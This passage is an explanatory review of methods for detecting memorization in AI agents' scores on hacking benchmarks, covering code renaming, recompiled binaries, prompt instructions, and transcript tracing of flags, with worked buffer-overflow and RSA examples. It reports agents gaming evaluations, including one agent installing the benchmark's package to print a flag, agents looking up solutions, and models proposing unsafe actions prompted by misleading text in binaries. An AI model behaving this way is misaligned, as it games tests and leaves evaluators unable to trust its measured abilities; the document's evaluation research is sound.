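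With renaming alone, Codex found 22 of the 40 vulnerabilities (55.0%), down from 25 (62.5%). The renaming covered only functions whose names contained words such as "input", "path" or "exec", so a full renaming might have lowered the number further. But a difference of three could also be due to chance.

Heavier changes had much larger effects. The table compares the original programs with versions altered by two tools. JS-Obfuscator, a conventional tool, renames variables, encodes text and rearranges the order in which the code runs. AntiAgent, the researchers' own tool, adds code meant to mislead an AI agent. For example, the added code may make a cleaned copy of a dangerous input, while the program goes on using the original.

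| Agent | Original | JS-Obfuscator | AntiAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-6.1-sol | 62.5% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 52.5% | 45.0% |
| ZCode with GLM-5.3 | 70.0% | 52.5% | 27.5% |
| OpenAnt with GPT-6.1-sol | 87.5% | 47.5% | 35.0% |

Claude Code found every vulnerability in the original programs but only about half after conventional obfuscation, a fall of 47.5 percentage points. These programs had no published solutions to memorize, but a tester who saw the same fall on an old, public benchmark might blame memorization. JS-Obfuscator accidentally disabled 3 of the 40 vulnerabilities, which explains a small part of the fall.

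AntiAgent disabled none, and its programs passed all 10,062 of the projects' own tests. They would therefore pass any check with a reference solution, yet they were far harder for every agent. This is direct evidence that a change can preserve a program's behavior but not its difficulty.

Rewriting doesn't always have this effect. When Tian and colleagues had a language model rewrite the programs in a single pass, without AntiAgent's rules, Codex still found 62.5% of the vulnerabilities, but the rewritten programs passed only 79% of the project tests. A tester who wants a mild change could start with this kind of rewrite, but would have to discard the programs it breaks.

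### Whether scores fall more on familiar code

If memorization causes part of the drop in scores on rewritten code, the drop should be larger for code the model knows better. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) tests this by rewriting programs from two sets of real Java bugs, Defects4J and GitBug-Java, and measuring how many bugs the models can still fix. Renaming significantly lowered Claude 3.7's repair rate, and scores fell most clearly on Defects4J.

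For three open-weight models, Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 and Mistral-7B, the researchers also measured familiarity by the probability each model assigned to the original code. The repair rate tended to fall more for code with a higher probability, with small to medium correlations. Memorization would produce this pattern, but it could also arise without memorization, because models also assign a high probability to conventional code with obvious names, and renaming such code removes more useful information.

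*ALIAS* (2026) comes closer to separating the two. The researchers replaced all the author-chosen names in 111 specifications written in TLA+, a language for describing how a system should behave. Under the benchmark's usual grading, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 28.3% to 18.2% correct. Most of this fall occurred because the grader required names that the task description never gave. When the researchers graded the specifications by behavior instead, the fall was only 3.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 7.3. GPT-5 showed no fall. CTF graders avoid this problem because they check only the flag, but renaming a web address or function could still break a script that the challenge depends on.

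The researchers also trained smaller models on the tasks, after which those models assigned a higher probability to the reference specifications. Renaming removed only about half of this increase, so a renaming test can miss a large part of what a model has memorized. Even on tasks the models had never seen, renaming lowered the scores by 4.9 points for Qwen and 1.3 for Gemma. The researchers conclude that a lower score after renaming isn't enough to show memorization.

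### Anonymized targets

A tester can also hide the name of the whole target. Many hacking tests use Vulhub, a public collection of ready-made software packages, called images, each with a known vulnerability. If an agent sees that a target comes from Vulhub, it may recall the published instructions for attacking it.

In *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) chose 120 Vulhub images at random and anonymized them so that the agents wouldn't recognize the collection. They left out Hack The Box challenges because models had probably trained on the write-ups. Their system, CHECKMATE, gained control of a command line on the target in 88% of its attempts. They report no comparison with the original image names, so the effect of the anonymization is unknown.

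Anonymizing the Vulhub images probably has a limited effect. An agent still has to find out what software is running before it can attack it, and CHECKMATE chooses its attacks based on the application it has identified. Once an agent knows the application and its version, it can recall a published attack without knowing that the target came from Vulhub. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, a review of automated hacking systems, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly say that anonymizing the images prevents an agent from recognizing a target by name but does not remove its memory of how to exploit the vulnerability.

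By Angulo and colleagues' criterion, a model's memory of a known attack is contamination if the test is about finding new vulnerabilities, but not if it is about breaking into outdated software, since professional security testers also look up known attacks. To test whether a model can find new vulnerabilities, the evaluator has to change the vulnerability itself or use an unpublished one.

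## Changing and recompiling binaries

In many reverse engineering and memory-exploitation challenges, the player gets a compiled program, called a binary, without its source code. The published solution often depends on exact numbers from that file, such as an address or the distance between two variables. If a tester recompiles the program so that these numbers change, a memorized script no longer works, but a solver who studies the new file can find the new numbers. Recompiling may also change how hard the challenge is.

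### What a compiled program reveals

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and the same source can produce very different files. *Fool Me If You Can* (Kim et al., 2026) lists the processor, file format, compiler and optimization level among the causes. There are several ways even to set rax, one of the processor's storage slots, to zero. The instruction "mov rax, 0" copies a zero into it, while "xor rax, rax" gets zero by combining the slot with itself.

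The optimization level controls how much the compiler rearranges the program to make it faster. At level O0, the instructions follow the source closely. At O3, the compiler makes large changes, such as inlining, which copies a function's code into the places that call it. A separate step called stripping removes the names of the program's own functions and variables.

The table shows the details a solver can find in a binary and how each kind of change usually affects them. The stack is the memory that holds a function's local variables.

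| What the file reveals | Does a write-up record it? | After stripping | After resizing a buffer | After switching compiler or optimization level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function names | Often | Gone | Same | Same, but inlined functions may vanish |
| Prompts and error messages | Often | Same | Same | Usually the same |
| Constants, such as keys | Yes, in the script | Same | Same | Same values, often stored elsewhere |
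| Addresses | Yes, in many exploits | Same | May shift | Usually different |
| Distances on the stack | Yes, for buffer overflows | Same | Usually different | Often different |
| Shape of the code | Sometimes, as a pasted listing | Same | Nearly the same | Often very different |

*CREBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows one function from an encryption program compiled in different ways, as displayed by a decompiler, a tool that reconstructs approximate source code from a binary. The function moves from address 0x101389 in the O0 version to 0x1010e0 in the O3 version, and grows from about 60 lines to more than 400. But both versions contain the same error message, "Bad input hex", so a model that recognized the program by its messages would still recognize it. Both are stripped, but the names of library functions such as memcmp remain because the program needs them to find the library's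 code when it runs.

Stripping a binary is a weak test of memorization on its own, because it removes symbol names that would help any model, whether or not it has memorized the solution. A memorized script that uses addresses or offsets also still works on the stripped binary.

### An offset that a memorized script would get wrong

*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* gives simplified source code for puffin, a challenge from the CSAW competition. The program sets aside 32 bytes for the player's input but accepts up to 48, including a closing zero byte. The player has to enter input long enough to overwrite a neighboring variable and change its value.

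A similar program might accept the player only if the neighboring variable contains the word OPEN. A published script for it would send 32 filler characters and then OPEN. The table counts positions from 0.

| Version | Buffer | Checked variable | Where the script puts OPEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0–31 | 32–35 | 32–35, in the variable |
| Buffer enlarged to 40 bytes | 0–39 | 40–43 | 32–35, still in the buffer |

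In the second version, the script leaves the variable untouched and fails. The method is the same, though, and a solver who reads the new program can see that the distance is now 40.

This change is easy to get wrong. If the program checked only that the variable had changed, a script that filled all 48 bytes would work on both versions, so changing the buffer size would not test for memorization. If the tester enlarged the buffer to 48 bytes without raising the input limit, the input could not overflow the buffer and the challenge would be impossible to solve. Compilers can also leave gaps between variables or reorder them, so the tester has to measure the new distance between the buffer and the variable in the binary instead of calculating it from the source.

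### The surface mutations in Reveree

Benkraouda and colleagues favor reverse engineering challenges partly because a tester can modify the binary while keeping the analysis equally difficult. But in their own experiment, which they call surface mutations, they renamed the challenge in one condition and paraphrased its description in the other. They made both changes by hand and kept the meaning the same. The agent still received the original binary, with the same flag, messages and addresses.

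Opus 4.7, Codex and GPT-5 attempted challenges from picoCTF and NYU CTF Bench. Each model attempted only those it had solved in the main experiment, so every score before the change is 100%. The prompt, tools and agent software stayed the same. The software, D-CIPHER, has one model plan the attack and direct others that run the commands. Each model had one attempt at each version of a challenge.

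The table shows the scores after each change, with the counts that best fit the published percentages and exact 95% intervals.

| Challenges | Model | After renaming | After paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| picoCTF | Opus 4.7 | 96% (24 of 25; 80–100%) | 100% (25 of 25; 86–100%) |
| picoCTF | Codex | 95% (21 of 22; 77–100%) | 95% (21 of 22; 77–100%) |
| picoCTF | GPT-5 | 95% (about 20 of 21; 76–100%) | 95% (about 20 of 21; 76–100%) |
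| NYU CTF Bench | Opus 4.7 | 92% (24 of 26; 75–99%) | 92% (24 of 26; 75–99%) |
| NYU CTF Bench | Codex | 81% (13 of 16; 54–96%) | 88% (14 of 16; 62–98%) |
| NYU CTF Bench | GPT-5 | 70% (14 of 20; 46–88%) | 75% (15 of 20; 51–91%) |

Benkraouda and colleagues interpret fewer solves as a sign that the model relied on the old name or description. Because the models still solved most of the challenges they had solved before, the researchers conclude that the models combine analysis with memorization.

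The experiment is weak evidence for either half of that conclusion. As in the study by Zhu and colleagues, testing a model only on challenges it has already solved makes its score likely to fall even without memorization. Suppose a model has a 75% chance of solving each of a group of challenges in any one run. If the tester reruns only the challenges the model solved, without changing them, the score will fall from 100% to about 75%. GPT-5 scored 75% on NYU CTF Bench after the paraphrasing. Benkraouda and colleagues report no second run of the unchanged challenges, which would have shown how much of the fall was due to chance.

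Another part of their study gives a rough substitute. They ran four models on the original challenges with four prompting strategies. Of the cases that a model solved with at least one strategy, it solved 72% with all four and 10% with only one. So a model that solved a challenge with one strategy failed it with another about 8 to 10% of the time, depending on how the remaining cases divide between two and three strategies. In the mutation experiment, the models lost a total of about 14 of 130 solves (11%) to renaming and about 11 (8%) to paraphrasing, which is about the same share as they lost by switching strategies. The comparison is loose, because some strategies really do help and one of the four models wasn't in the mutation experiment. Still, it suggests that memorization isn't needed to explain most of the losses.

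The solves that survived don't establish genuine analysis either, because a memorized flag, address or script would still have worked.

Benkraouda and colleagues also measured how many of eight stages of reverse engineering each run went through, from identifying the file type to submitting the flag. A model that lost a memorized shortcut should have gone through more stages, just as it should have made more tool calls in Evolve-CTF. But on picoCTF, where nearly all the runs still succeeded, the share of stages completed fell by 3 to 12 percentage points.

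### Whether the models that recalled flags lost more

In the recall probe, only Opus 4.7 produced any complete flags, and both were from picoCTF. But it lost only one picoCTF solve after the renaming and none after the paraphrasing, no more than the other two models. All three models also recalled more on picoCTF but lost more solves on NYU CTF Bench, which is evidence against a simple memory explanation of the losses.

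Three models are too few to show that recall protects a model from losing solves, and the two sets also differ in difficulty. The models had originally solved 81 to 93% of the picoCTF challenges but 28 to 48% of those from NYU CTF Bench. Their solves on the harder set were probably less reliable, so a second run would lose more of them even if the challenges were unchanged.

Some names also contain hints. One of the NYU challenges is called whataxor, which suggests XOR, a basic operation for combining bits, often used in simple ciphers. A new name without this hint would make the challenge slightly harder for someone who had never seen it.

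The models may still have memorized how to solve some NYU challenges without memorizing their flags, and the name or description may have helped them recall the method. A step probe run first with the old name and then with the new one could test this.

### Compiler settings change the difficulty

Chen and colleagues compiled their programs in different ways to make challenges of different difficulty. Each program encrypts the player's input with a hidden key and compares the result with a stored encrypted text. The player has to find the input that gives a match. The benchmark combines 48 ciphers, three ways of hiding the key and three difficulty levels, for 432 challenges.

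An agent earns up to 25 points each for naming the cipher, finding the key, writing a program that does the same encryption, and recovering the flag. Eight models each had three attempts at every challenge, and the best attempt counted. The table shows how the levels differ. Signsrch is an ordinary search tool that recognizes ciphers by their constants.

| Level | How the program was built | Ciphers that signsrch recognized | Model scores |
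|---|---|---|---|
| O0 | Without optimization | 20 of 48 | Highest |
| O3 | With heavy optimization | 20 of 48 | Lower for every model |
| Const-XOR | As O3, with the cipher's constants disguised until the program runs | 1 of 48 | Lowest for every model |

Optimization made it harder to follow how the program built its key, so the models found fewer keys. Disguising the constants mainly stopped them from identifying the cipher.

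GPT-5.4 had the best overall result, with 64.0 points and 59% of the flags. On 48 of the hardest challenges, which combined Const-XOR with a key from a weak random number generator, it scored 47.6 points and found 39.6% of the flags, so its average on the other 384 must have been about 66. The compilation may not account for all of this 18-point gap. The key method also differed, and Chen and colleagues describe the lower score as the best of three attempts in one place and as a single attempt in another.

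Memory of published solutions can't easily explain these drops, because Chen and colleagues wrote all 48 ciphers from scratch, which took about 100 hours, and gave each challenge a random flag.

The signsrch results also show the limits of checking difficulty with an automatic tool. Signsrch recognized the same number of ciphers at O0 and O3, but every model did worse at O3. Two more advanced tools, angr and S2E, did not help compare the levels because they timed out after an hour on every case.

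Hiding constants has another problem as a memory test, because models can recognize them from general knowledge. The models averaged 91.7 points on the well-known cipher RC4 but 13.2 on the obscure SC2000. When GPT-5.4-mini couldn't identify a cipher, it often guessed the most familiar one, and it gave AES as a wrong answer 306 times. Disguising a cipher's constants in a public challenge would therefore lower the scores even of models that had never seen the write-up.

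### What a recompiled challenge has to keep the same

No study of AI agents seems to have recompiled published hacking challenges to test for memorization, though a less prominent one may exist. In such a test, the new version should change only values that a memorized script contains and that any solver can read from the file, such as the buffer size in the example above. The compiler and its version, the optimization level, symbol stripping and any built-in protections should stay the same.

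Testers often don't know how the organizers compiled the original binary. They can get around this by rebuilding the unchanged source as a control, then comparing a model's results on the control with its results on a second copy built the same way but with new values. A difference between the model's results on the published file and on the control shows only the combined effect of recompilation and any memory tied to the exact file.

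Keeping the protections the same matters because a compiler can silently remove the weakness. In the program that Chen and colleagues show, the O0 version displays text with the function printf, while the O3 version uses __printf_chk, a variant with added safety checks. In puffin, the same setting can replace the function that reads the input with one that stops the program when the input is too long. Optimization can also remove the variable the player is supposed to overwrite. If nothing in the source changes that variable after it is first set, the compiler may assume it never changes and delete the code that reveals the flag.

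Templates make it easier to change only the intended values. *Preventing Cheating in Hands-on Lab Assignments* (2022) describes an older teaching system, SERA, in which each exercise consists of a template, the permitted range for each value, and functions that check the student's answer. *CrackMeBench* (2026) uses a similar method to test AI agents on programs that ask for a password or license key. A random seed determines the passwords, constants and tables, and the software compiles and strips each program automatically. A tester could keep the build settings and change only the seed. But the benchmark does not change its public challenges, so comparing them with the generated ones would not compare two versions of the same challenge.

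The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes 12 private templates for memory exploitation challenges, each of which can produce many challenges with different memory layouts. Four models, all now outdated, solved only one or two of the 12 with ten attempts at each. These scores are too low for a drop to show anything about memorization.

The tester must also compare the same challenges before and after the change. *REFORGE* (2026), which tests whether models can suggest names for functions in compiled programs, shows how recompiling can distort such a comparison. The researchers could reliably match 87.2% of eligible functions to their source code at the lowest optimization level, but only 65.9% at the highest. The scores at different levels therefore covered different sets of functions, and the functions that remained were simpler than average. If a tester discards the challenges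 that break during recompilation, the remaining ones may also be easier, so the tester should remove the same challenges from the original set before comparing scores.

### Checking the new version

The reference solution contains the same fixed numbers as a published script, so the tester has to update them before running it. The updated script should then solve the new version. Running the old script unchanged is also useful, because if it still works, the change hasn't removed the advantage of memorizing it.

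Next, the tester can give both versions the same ordinary inputs and compare what they do. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) does this for RARE-Bench, a set of related programs for studying how misleading text in a binary affects AI analysis. The test records each program's exit status (a number that reports whether the program finished normally), output, error-message handling, and side effects such as changes to files. All 120 versions in the first part of the study passed, although the altered files differed from the originals in thousands of bytes. A byte-by-byte comparison would therefore not have shown whether they behaved the same way.

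Santos-Grueiro notes that such a check covers only the chosen inputs and doesn't prove that two programs are fully equivalent. It also provides little evidence of how an AI agent will respond to the programs. In a later part of the study, the misleading text called for an unsafe action, and two models proposed it in 35 of 40 cases. They never did so with the clean versions.

For exploitation challenges, the tester has to check separately that the changed program still has the weakness. Testing ordinary inputs won't confirm this, because a program with the weakness repaired would behave differently only when the input is too long. The tester should therefore run the updated reference solution in a debugger, which shows the program's memory as it runs, and confirm that it succeeds through the intended weakness. In the buffer example, the input should overwrite the checked variable, and nothing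 else should reveal the flag.

Last, the tester checks whether recompiling has introduced new shortcuts. If the original program decodes a stored flag while it runs, an optimizing compiler may decode it during compilation and leave the flag as readable text in the file. The reference solution would still work, but an agent could find the flag with a text search. The tester can run the same search before using the new version.

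An agent's use of an old number after the tester has changed it can also be direct evidence of memory, like a stale flag. Suppose an agent's first script for the 40-byte version skips 32 bytes, although nothing in the new file suggests that number. The agent may have remembered 32 from a write-up or guessed it because it is a common buffer size. An old function address would be much stronger evidence, provided the tester has made sure it no longer appears in the files.

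### When the source is missing

If the organizers never published the source code, the tester can still make some changes directly to the binary, such as stripping it or replacing a stored constant with another of the same length. Enlarging a buffer is much harder, because the tester has to find and correct every instruction that refers to a variable that has moved.

Uhm and colleagues describe tools that rewrite a program's instructions without the source code. They can replace an instruction with an equivalent one, reorder instructions that don't depend on each other, or swap the storage slots the program uses. Working on binaries is slow and doesn't always succeed. When the researchers applied a full set of changes to 620 programs, 23 failed to finish within two hours.

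These rewrites change how the code looks but generally leave the buffer and the data around it in the same places. A memorized offset would still work, so the rewrites are better for testing whether an agent recognizes the code than whether it remembers the exploit script.

The tester could instead decompile the program, edit the result and compile it again. But decompiled code often needs repairs before it will compile. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026) tests how well language models make these repairs, and finds that code with memory operations is among the hardest to fix. This is a serious drawback for exploitation challenges, which depend on exactly how a program uses memory. Even if the repaired code compiles, the new binary will have a different memory layout, which may remove the original weakness.

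When none of this works, a tester can use private challenges. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) introduces SRE-Bench, a reverse engineering benchmark whose developers keep the binaries private and run other researchers' models on them by request. This protects future tests from published solutions, but outsiders can't inspect the challenges for mistakes. Testers also can't use SRE-Bench to measure how much memorization contributed to a model's score on an older public benchmark, because the private challenges aren't altered versions of the public ones.

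## Evidence from instructions and from comparing groups of challenges

Changing a challenge takes work and may make it harder. Some researchers have instead left the challenges unchanged and either told the agent not to use its memory or compared scores on material the model was more likely to have seen with scores on material it was less likely to have seen. These methods take less work, but the scores can still differ for reasons other than memory.

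### Telling an agent not to use its memory

In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) ran the agent software D-CIPHER on 180 problems from NYU CTF Bench, both with its normal prompt and with an added instruction. The instruction began "Do not use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment" and told the agent to rely only on its own reasoning. The researchers wanted to stop the agent from recalling flags and write-ups but still let it use general security knowledge. The agent had up to three attempts at each problem, at a cost of about $3 each, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

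The table shows the results, with p-values from a test that treats the two conditions as unrelated samples.

| Model | Normal prompt | With the instruction | Fall | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 26 of 180 (14.4%) | 17 of 180 (9.4%) | 5.0 points | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23 of 180 (12.8%) | 18 of 180 (10.0%) | 2.8 points | 0.41 |
| Both | 49 of 360 (13.6%) | 35 of 360 (9.7%) | 3.9 points | 0.10 |

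The number of solves fell by 29%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a significant part of D-CIPHER's success on this benchmark probably came from contamination.

The fall could also be due to chance. Across both conditions, the agent solved 84 of 720 problems, or 11.7%. The standard error of the difference between conditions is √(0.117 × 0.883 × 2/360), or 2.4 points, so the fall of 3.9 points is about 1.6 standard errors. If the instruction had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 10% of the time.

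A paired test might give a clearer answer, because the agent attempted the same problems in both conditions. The number of solves fell by 14, so the agent lost 14 more problems than it gained. McNemar's exact test would give a p-value below 5% if the agent gained 15 or fewer problems, but not if it gained more. The published totals don't show how many it gained.

### What else the instruction may have changed

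Even if the fall is real, memorized solutions may not be the cause. "Pre-trained knowledge" could include everything a model knows about cryptography or Linux, so a model that took the instruction literally might avoid a standard attack or give up sooner. In the main experiments, 28% of D-CIPHER's failed attempts ended because the agent gave up. If that share were higher with the instruction, it would suggest that the wording discouraged the agent, but Lee and colleagues don't report how the attempts with the instruction failed.

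The instruction was also meant to stop the agent from looking up solutions online. A version of D-CIPHER with a search tool often looked them up, and on one problem it installed the benchmark's own Python package and printed the flag. If the ordinary agent could also reach the web from its command line, part of the drop may come from fewer lookups. Flag recall alone seems unlikely to explain the drop, since the recall probe in Reveree got no complete NYU CTF Bench flags from the models it tested, although those were different models.

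A model may also be unable to ignore what it knows. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* with questions from forecasting tournaments. They told nine models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, then compared questions whose outcomes the models could have learned in training with questions settled after their training ended. The models did better on the first group. The instruction closed only 48% of this gap, even though the models' written reasoning rarely mentioned later events. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics, perhaps because knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress. If the same is true of hacking challenges, such an instruction would work worst on the most famous ones.

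*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) found a similar limit. Three models, prompted to ignore later facts, did so in about 82.5% of cases when the question asked for the fact directly, but in only about 19.2% when the fact merely affected the answer. For example, a model told to ignore everything after 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, not in 2021 after the pandemic delay. Two models trained to reason at length had success rates between 48% and 72% on these indirect questions. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) tests an improved prompt but cautions that it can't guarantee real forgetting.

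An agent told not to use its memory might avoid reciting a flag but still choose the attack it remembers from a write-up. Its score would then fall by less than memory had contributed. Kouremetis and colleagues found that instructions not to cheat made cheating less common across 22 models but did not eliminate it.

The instruction can therefore overstate the role of memory, by discouraging the model from using legitimate knowledge, or understate it, because the model doesn't fully obey. A tester could measure the first effect by giving the same instruction on challenges that the model can't have seen. Lee and colleagues had suitable challenges from five live competitions, but their agents solved only 6.3% of them, compared with 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench, perhaps partly because the live challenges were harder. A score that low can't fall much further, so the control would need easier unseen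 challenges.

### Challenges with and without official solutions

If memorizing solutions raises scores, models might do better on challenges whose solutions are online. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AICrypto*, checked this with 150 cryptography CTF challenges. They found official solutions online for 85 and none for the other 65. Seventeen models had three attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 actions per attempt.

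| Model | Official solution online | No official solution online |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 of 85 (47.1%) | 44 of 65 (67.7%) |
| o3, high effort | 40 of 85 (47.1%) | 41 of 65 (63.1%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 of 85 (25.9%) | 25 of 65 (38.5%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 of 85 (20.0%) | 19 of 65 (29.2%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9 of 85 (10.6%) | 9 of 65 (13.8%) |
| Average of all 17 | 27.0% | 42.0% |

All 17 models scored lower on the challenges with official solutions. (The paper lists 10.59% in both columns for DeepSeek-V3, but 9 of 65 is 13.8%.) Wang and colleagues take the lower scores as evidence that contamination has not meaningfully inflated the results.

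The size of the gap is a reason to doubt that conclusion. Having a solution online shouldn't make a challenge harder for a model, so the two groups must differ in some other way. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since Gemini's alone would arise only about 1% of the time if the groups were equally hard. The agreement between models adds little evidence, because they all attempted the same challenges. If the 85 challenges are harder, every model will tend to score lower on them.

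A difference in difficulty between the groups can hide the benefit of memory. Suppose that, without memorized solutions, the models would solve 22% of the first group and 42% of the second, and that memory adds 5 points to the first. The scores would then be 27% and 42%, as in the study.

We don't know why the first group would be harder. Organizers may be more likely to publish solutions to challenges that few players solved, or the competitions that publish solutions may set harder problems. Wang and colleagues collected the results of the top ten participants for 100 of the challenges to estimate human performance. Comparing human success rates in the two groups could show whether people also found the first group harder.

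The second group may also be contaminated, because a challenge with no official solution may still have a dozen write-ups by players, particularly if it was easy or came from a famous competition. The comparison would then be between two groups of challenges that the models could have memorized.

The age of the challenges also complicates the comparison. An older challenge has had more time to spread across the web, while the official solution to a recent one may have been published too late to be in a model's training data. GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff is June 2024, according to Lee and colleagues, but 80 of AICrypto's challenges date from 2024 and 22 from 2025. Some of the 85 solutions now online could not have been in its training data.

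Wang and colleagues also removed the original descriptions and put every challenge into a standard format. A model that would have recognized a challenge by its description has to recognize it from the code instead. This may have reduced the benefit of memory in both groups, so a model might score higher on the challenges in their original form.

Write-ups can also help with challenges they don't cover. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B's scores rose by 13.1 percentage points across three CTF benchmarks after it was trained on simulated solving sessions based on write-ups. The survey cautions that overlap between training and test competitions could account for some gains of this kind. Any general part of the improvement would appear in both of AICrypto's groups, so comparing them would not reveal it. This is a strength if the tester wants to detect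 only memory of particular challenges.

### Vulnerabilities in the training data

Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, also found no advantage from contamination, but on a different task. Their benchmark, CWE-Trace, contains 834 samples of Linux kernel code, with a vulnerable and a repaired version for each of 417 known vulnerabilities. The model has to say whether the code is vulnerable, without carrying out an attack or finding a flag.

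The researchers trained three models further on each of five public vulnerability datasets. About 60% of the benchmark's vulnerabilities from before 2025 also appear in at least one of these datasets. If the models had memorized the answers, they should have improved more on those vulnerabilities than on the others, but they didn't consistently do so. For example, after training on the LineVul dataset, Qwen3-4B improved by 33.2 points on vulnerabilities in the dataset and by 36.0 on those outside it.

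These results provide little evidence about memory in hacking challenges. Qwen3-4B gave a verdict on only 36.9% of the older samples before the extra training and on 96.3% afterwards. Most of its improvement came from answering more often, which would raise both scores and could hide a small effect of memory. The models also performed close to chance, with a best overall score of 52.1%, compared with 50% for random guessing. A model that can't make use of the code it is given may also fail to connect that code with something it saw in training.

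Zibaeirad and Vieira explain the lack of an advantage by estimating that 84% of the contaminated samples carried no usable memory signal. The percentage is of the 281 samples in the training datasets that share a vulnerability with the benchmark, not of the 834 test samples. Their calculation excludes 88 samples with the wrong category of weakness. It also excludes 49 samples from LineVul, because the vulnerable functions they checked in that dataset were only in a part held back from training.

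These numbers don't add up to 84%. Eleven of the LineVul samples also have the wrong category, so the two groups contain 88 + 49 − 11 = 126 different samples, or 45% of the 281. The other 155, or 55%, could still carry a signal. Even a sample with the wrong category could help train a model to detect that a function is vulnerable, which is enough for a yes-or-no answer.

In their check of LineVul, all eight vulnerabilities that they traced appeared in the dataset by name, but the models had trained only on safe versions of the code. Matching names can therefore overstate how much a model has seen. The same could happen with CTFs if a web page lists a challenge without explaining how to solve it.

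### Models with different training cutoffs

A tester can avoid comparing easy challenges with hard ones by giving the same challenges to models with different training cutoffs. Li and colleagues did this with forecasting questions settled in the last quarter of 2024, after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. They measured error by the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% for an event that happened scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09.

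On questions whose outcomes DeepSeek could have learned, it scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions whose answers neither model could have known, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1, scoring 0.23 against 0.21. DeepSeek therefore had an advantage only where it could have learned the outcome, which is good evidence that memory helped.

For CTFs, the tester would need some challenges published between the two models' cutoffs and others published after both. If the model with the later cutoff is simply better at hacking, it should lead on both groups. A larger lead on the first group would suggest memory, unless the model's greater skill helps more with the kind of challenge in that group.

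Finding enough recent material is difficult. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) tests whether agents can write attacks on operating system kernels. It does not report separate success rates for vulnerabilities from before and after the models' cutoffs, because only three vulnerabilities came after any model's cutoff and the groups also differed in difficulty and operating system. One model, Kimi K2.5, had no officially stated cutoff.

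### What changed versions of the same challenges would add

The CTFusion result suggests that memory helps, while AICrypto and CWE-Trace found no sign of it. These findings don't necessarily conflict. The 95% interval for CTFusion's fall runs from about −1 to 9 points, and other differences between AICrypto's groups are large enough that they could hide an effect of this size. The challenges also differ in age. CTFusion used challenges from 2017 to 2023, whose flags anyone can download, while 137 of AICrypto's 150 date from 2023 or later.

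A tester could learn more from AICrypto by changing all 150 challenges and comparing each with its original. In one of them, a program encrypts the same message m twice with RSA, using the same modulus n but the exponents 71 and 101. The player receives

c₁ = m⁷¹ mod n and c₂ = m¹⁰¹ mod n.

Because 37 × 71 − 26 × 101 = 1, the player can recover the message as c₁³⁷ × c₂⁻²⁶ mod n. If the tester changes the exponents from 71 and 101 to 67 and 103, the multipliers become 20 and −13, since 20 × 67 − 13 × 103 = 1. A memorized script that contains 37 and −26 no longer works. A player who knows the method can find the new multipliers the same way, so the difficulty should hardly change. AICrypto includes a solution to every challenge, and the tester can adapt these solutions to check the new versions.

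The tester could then use difference-in-differences to compare how much the model's solve rate fell in each group. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 40 to 32 solves on the 85 challenges with official solutions and from 44 to 41 on the other 65. Its solve rate would have fallen by 9.4 percentage points in the first group and 4.6 in the second. The 4.8-point difference would be evidence that the model had memorized some official solutions, even though it initially scored lower on that group. Memorized unofficial write-ups could also have contributed to the smaller drop, so the difference might understate the total effect of memorization.

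With one model and one run, this difference would be too uncertain to rely on. If the model lost 11 challenges and gained 3 in the first group, and lost 5 and gained 2 in the second, its 95% interval would run from about −7 to 16 points.

Changed versions of the challenges would also help explain CTFusion's result. A tester could run the agent on the original and changed versions, with and without the instruction. If the instruction works by blocking recall of old flags and constants, it should lower scores more on the originals. A similar drop on both versions would suggest that it discourages the agent from using helpful knowledge, or that it blocks memorized steps that still work after the change.

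## Reading transcripts for recalled flags

Comparing scores can show that memory probably helped an agent, but not which solves it helped with. A transcript can sometimes show whether memory helped in a single attempt. The clearest sign of recall is the model writing a correct flag before any command has printed it, when nothing it has seen or calculated would produce that flag.

To look for this, a reader finds the first place where the flag appears and then checks what came before it.

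| Where the flag first appears | What came before | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Output from the target | A working attack | A real solve |
| Output from the target | No attack | A flag left in the open |
| A web page | A search or download | Lookup |
| The model's reasoning | Steps that lead to the flag | Calculation |
| The model's reasoning | Nothing that leads to the flag | Recall, or a lucky guess |

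The reader has to search the agent's commands as well as their output, because a model that has memorized a flag can run a command that prints it. The flag then appears in the output even though the model had already typed it in the command.

### How CTF-Abacus traces a flag

Milner and colleagues built a tool called CTF-Abacus to do this for whole benchmarks. They ran the agent software D-CIPHER on 240 challenges with six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The challenges came from Cybench, InterCode-CTF, a Hack The Box collection and a small benchmark called CTFTiny. The models made 1,435 attempts in total, about one per model for each challenge.

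D-CIPHER divides the work among several agents, so its records are not in a single sequence. CTF-Abacus first puts them in order by inserting each agent's steps at the point where the planner assigned that agent its task. A step consists of a tool call and its output. CTF-Abacus keeps the model's reasoning separately because a flag may appear there first.

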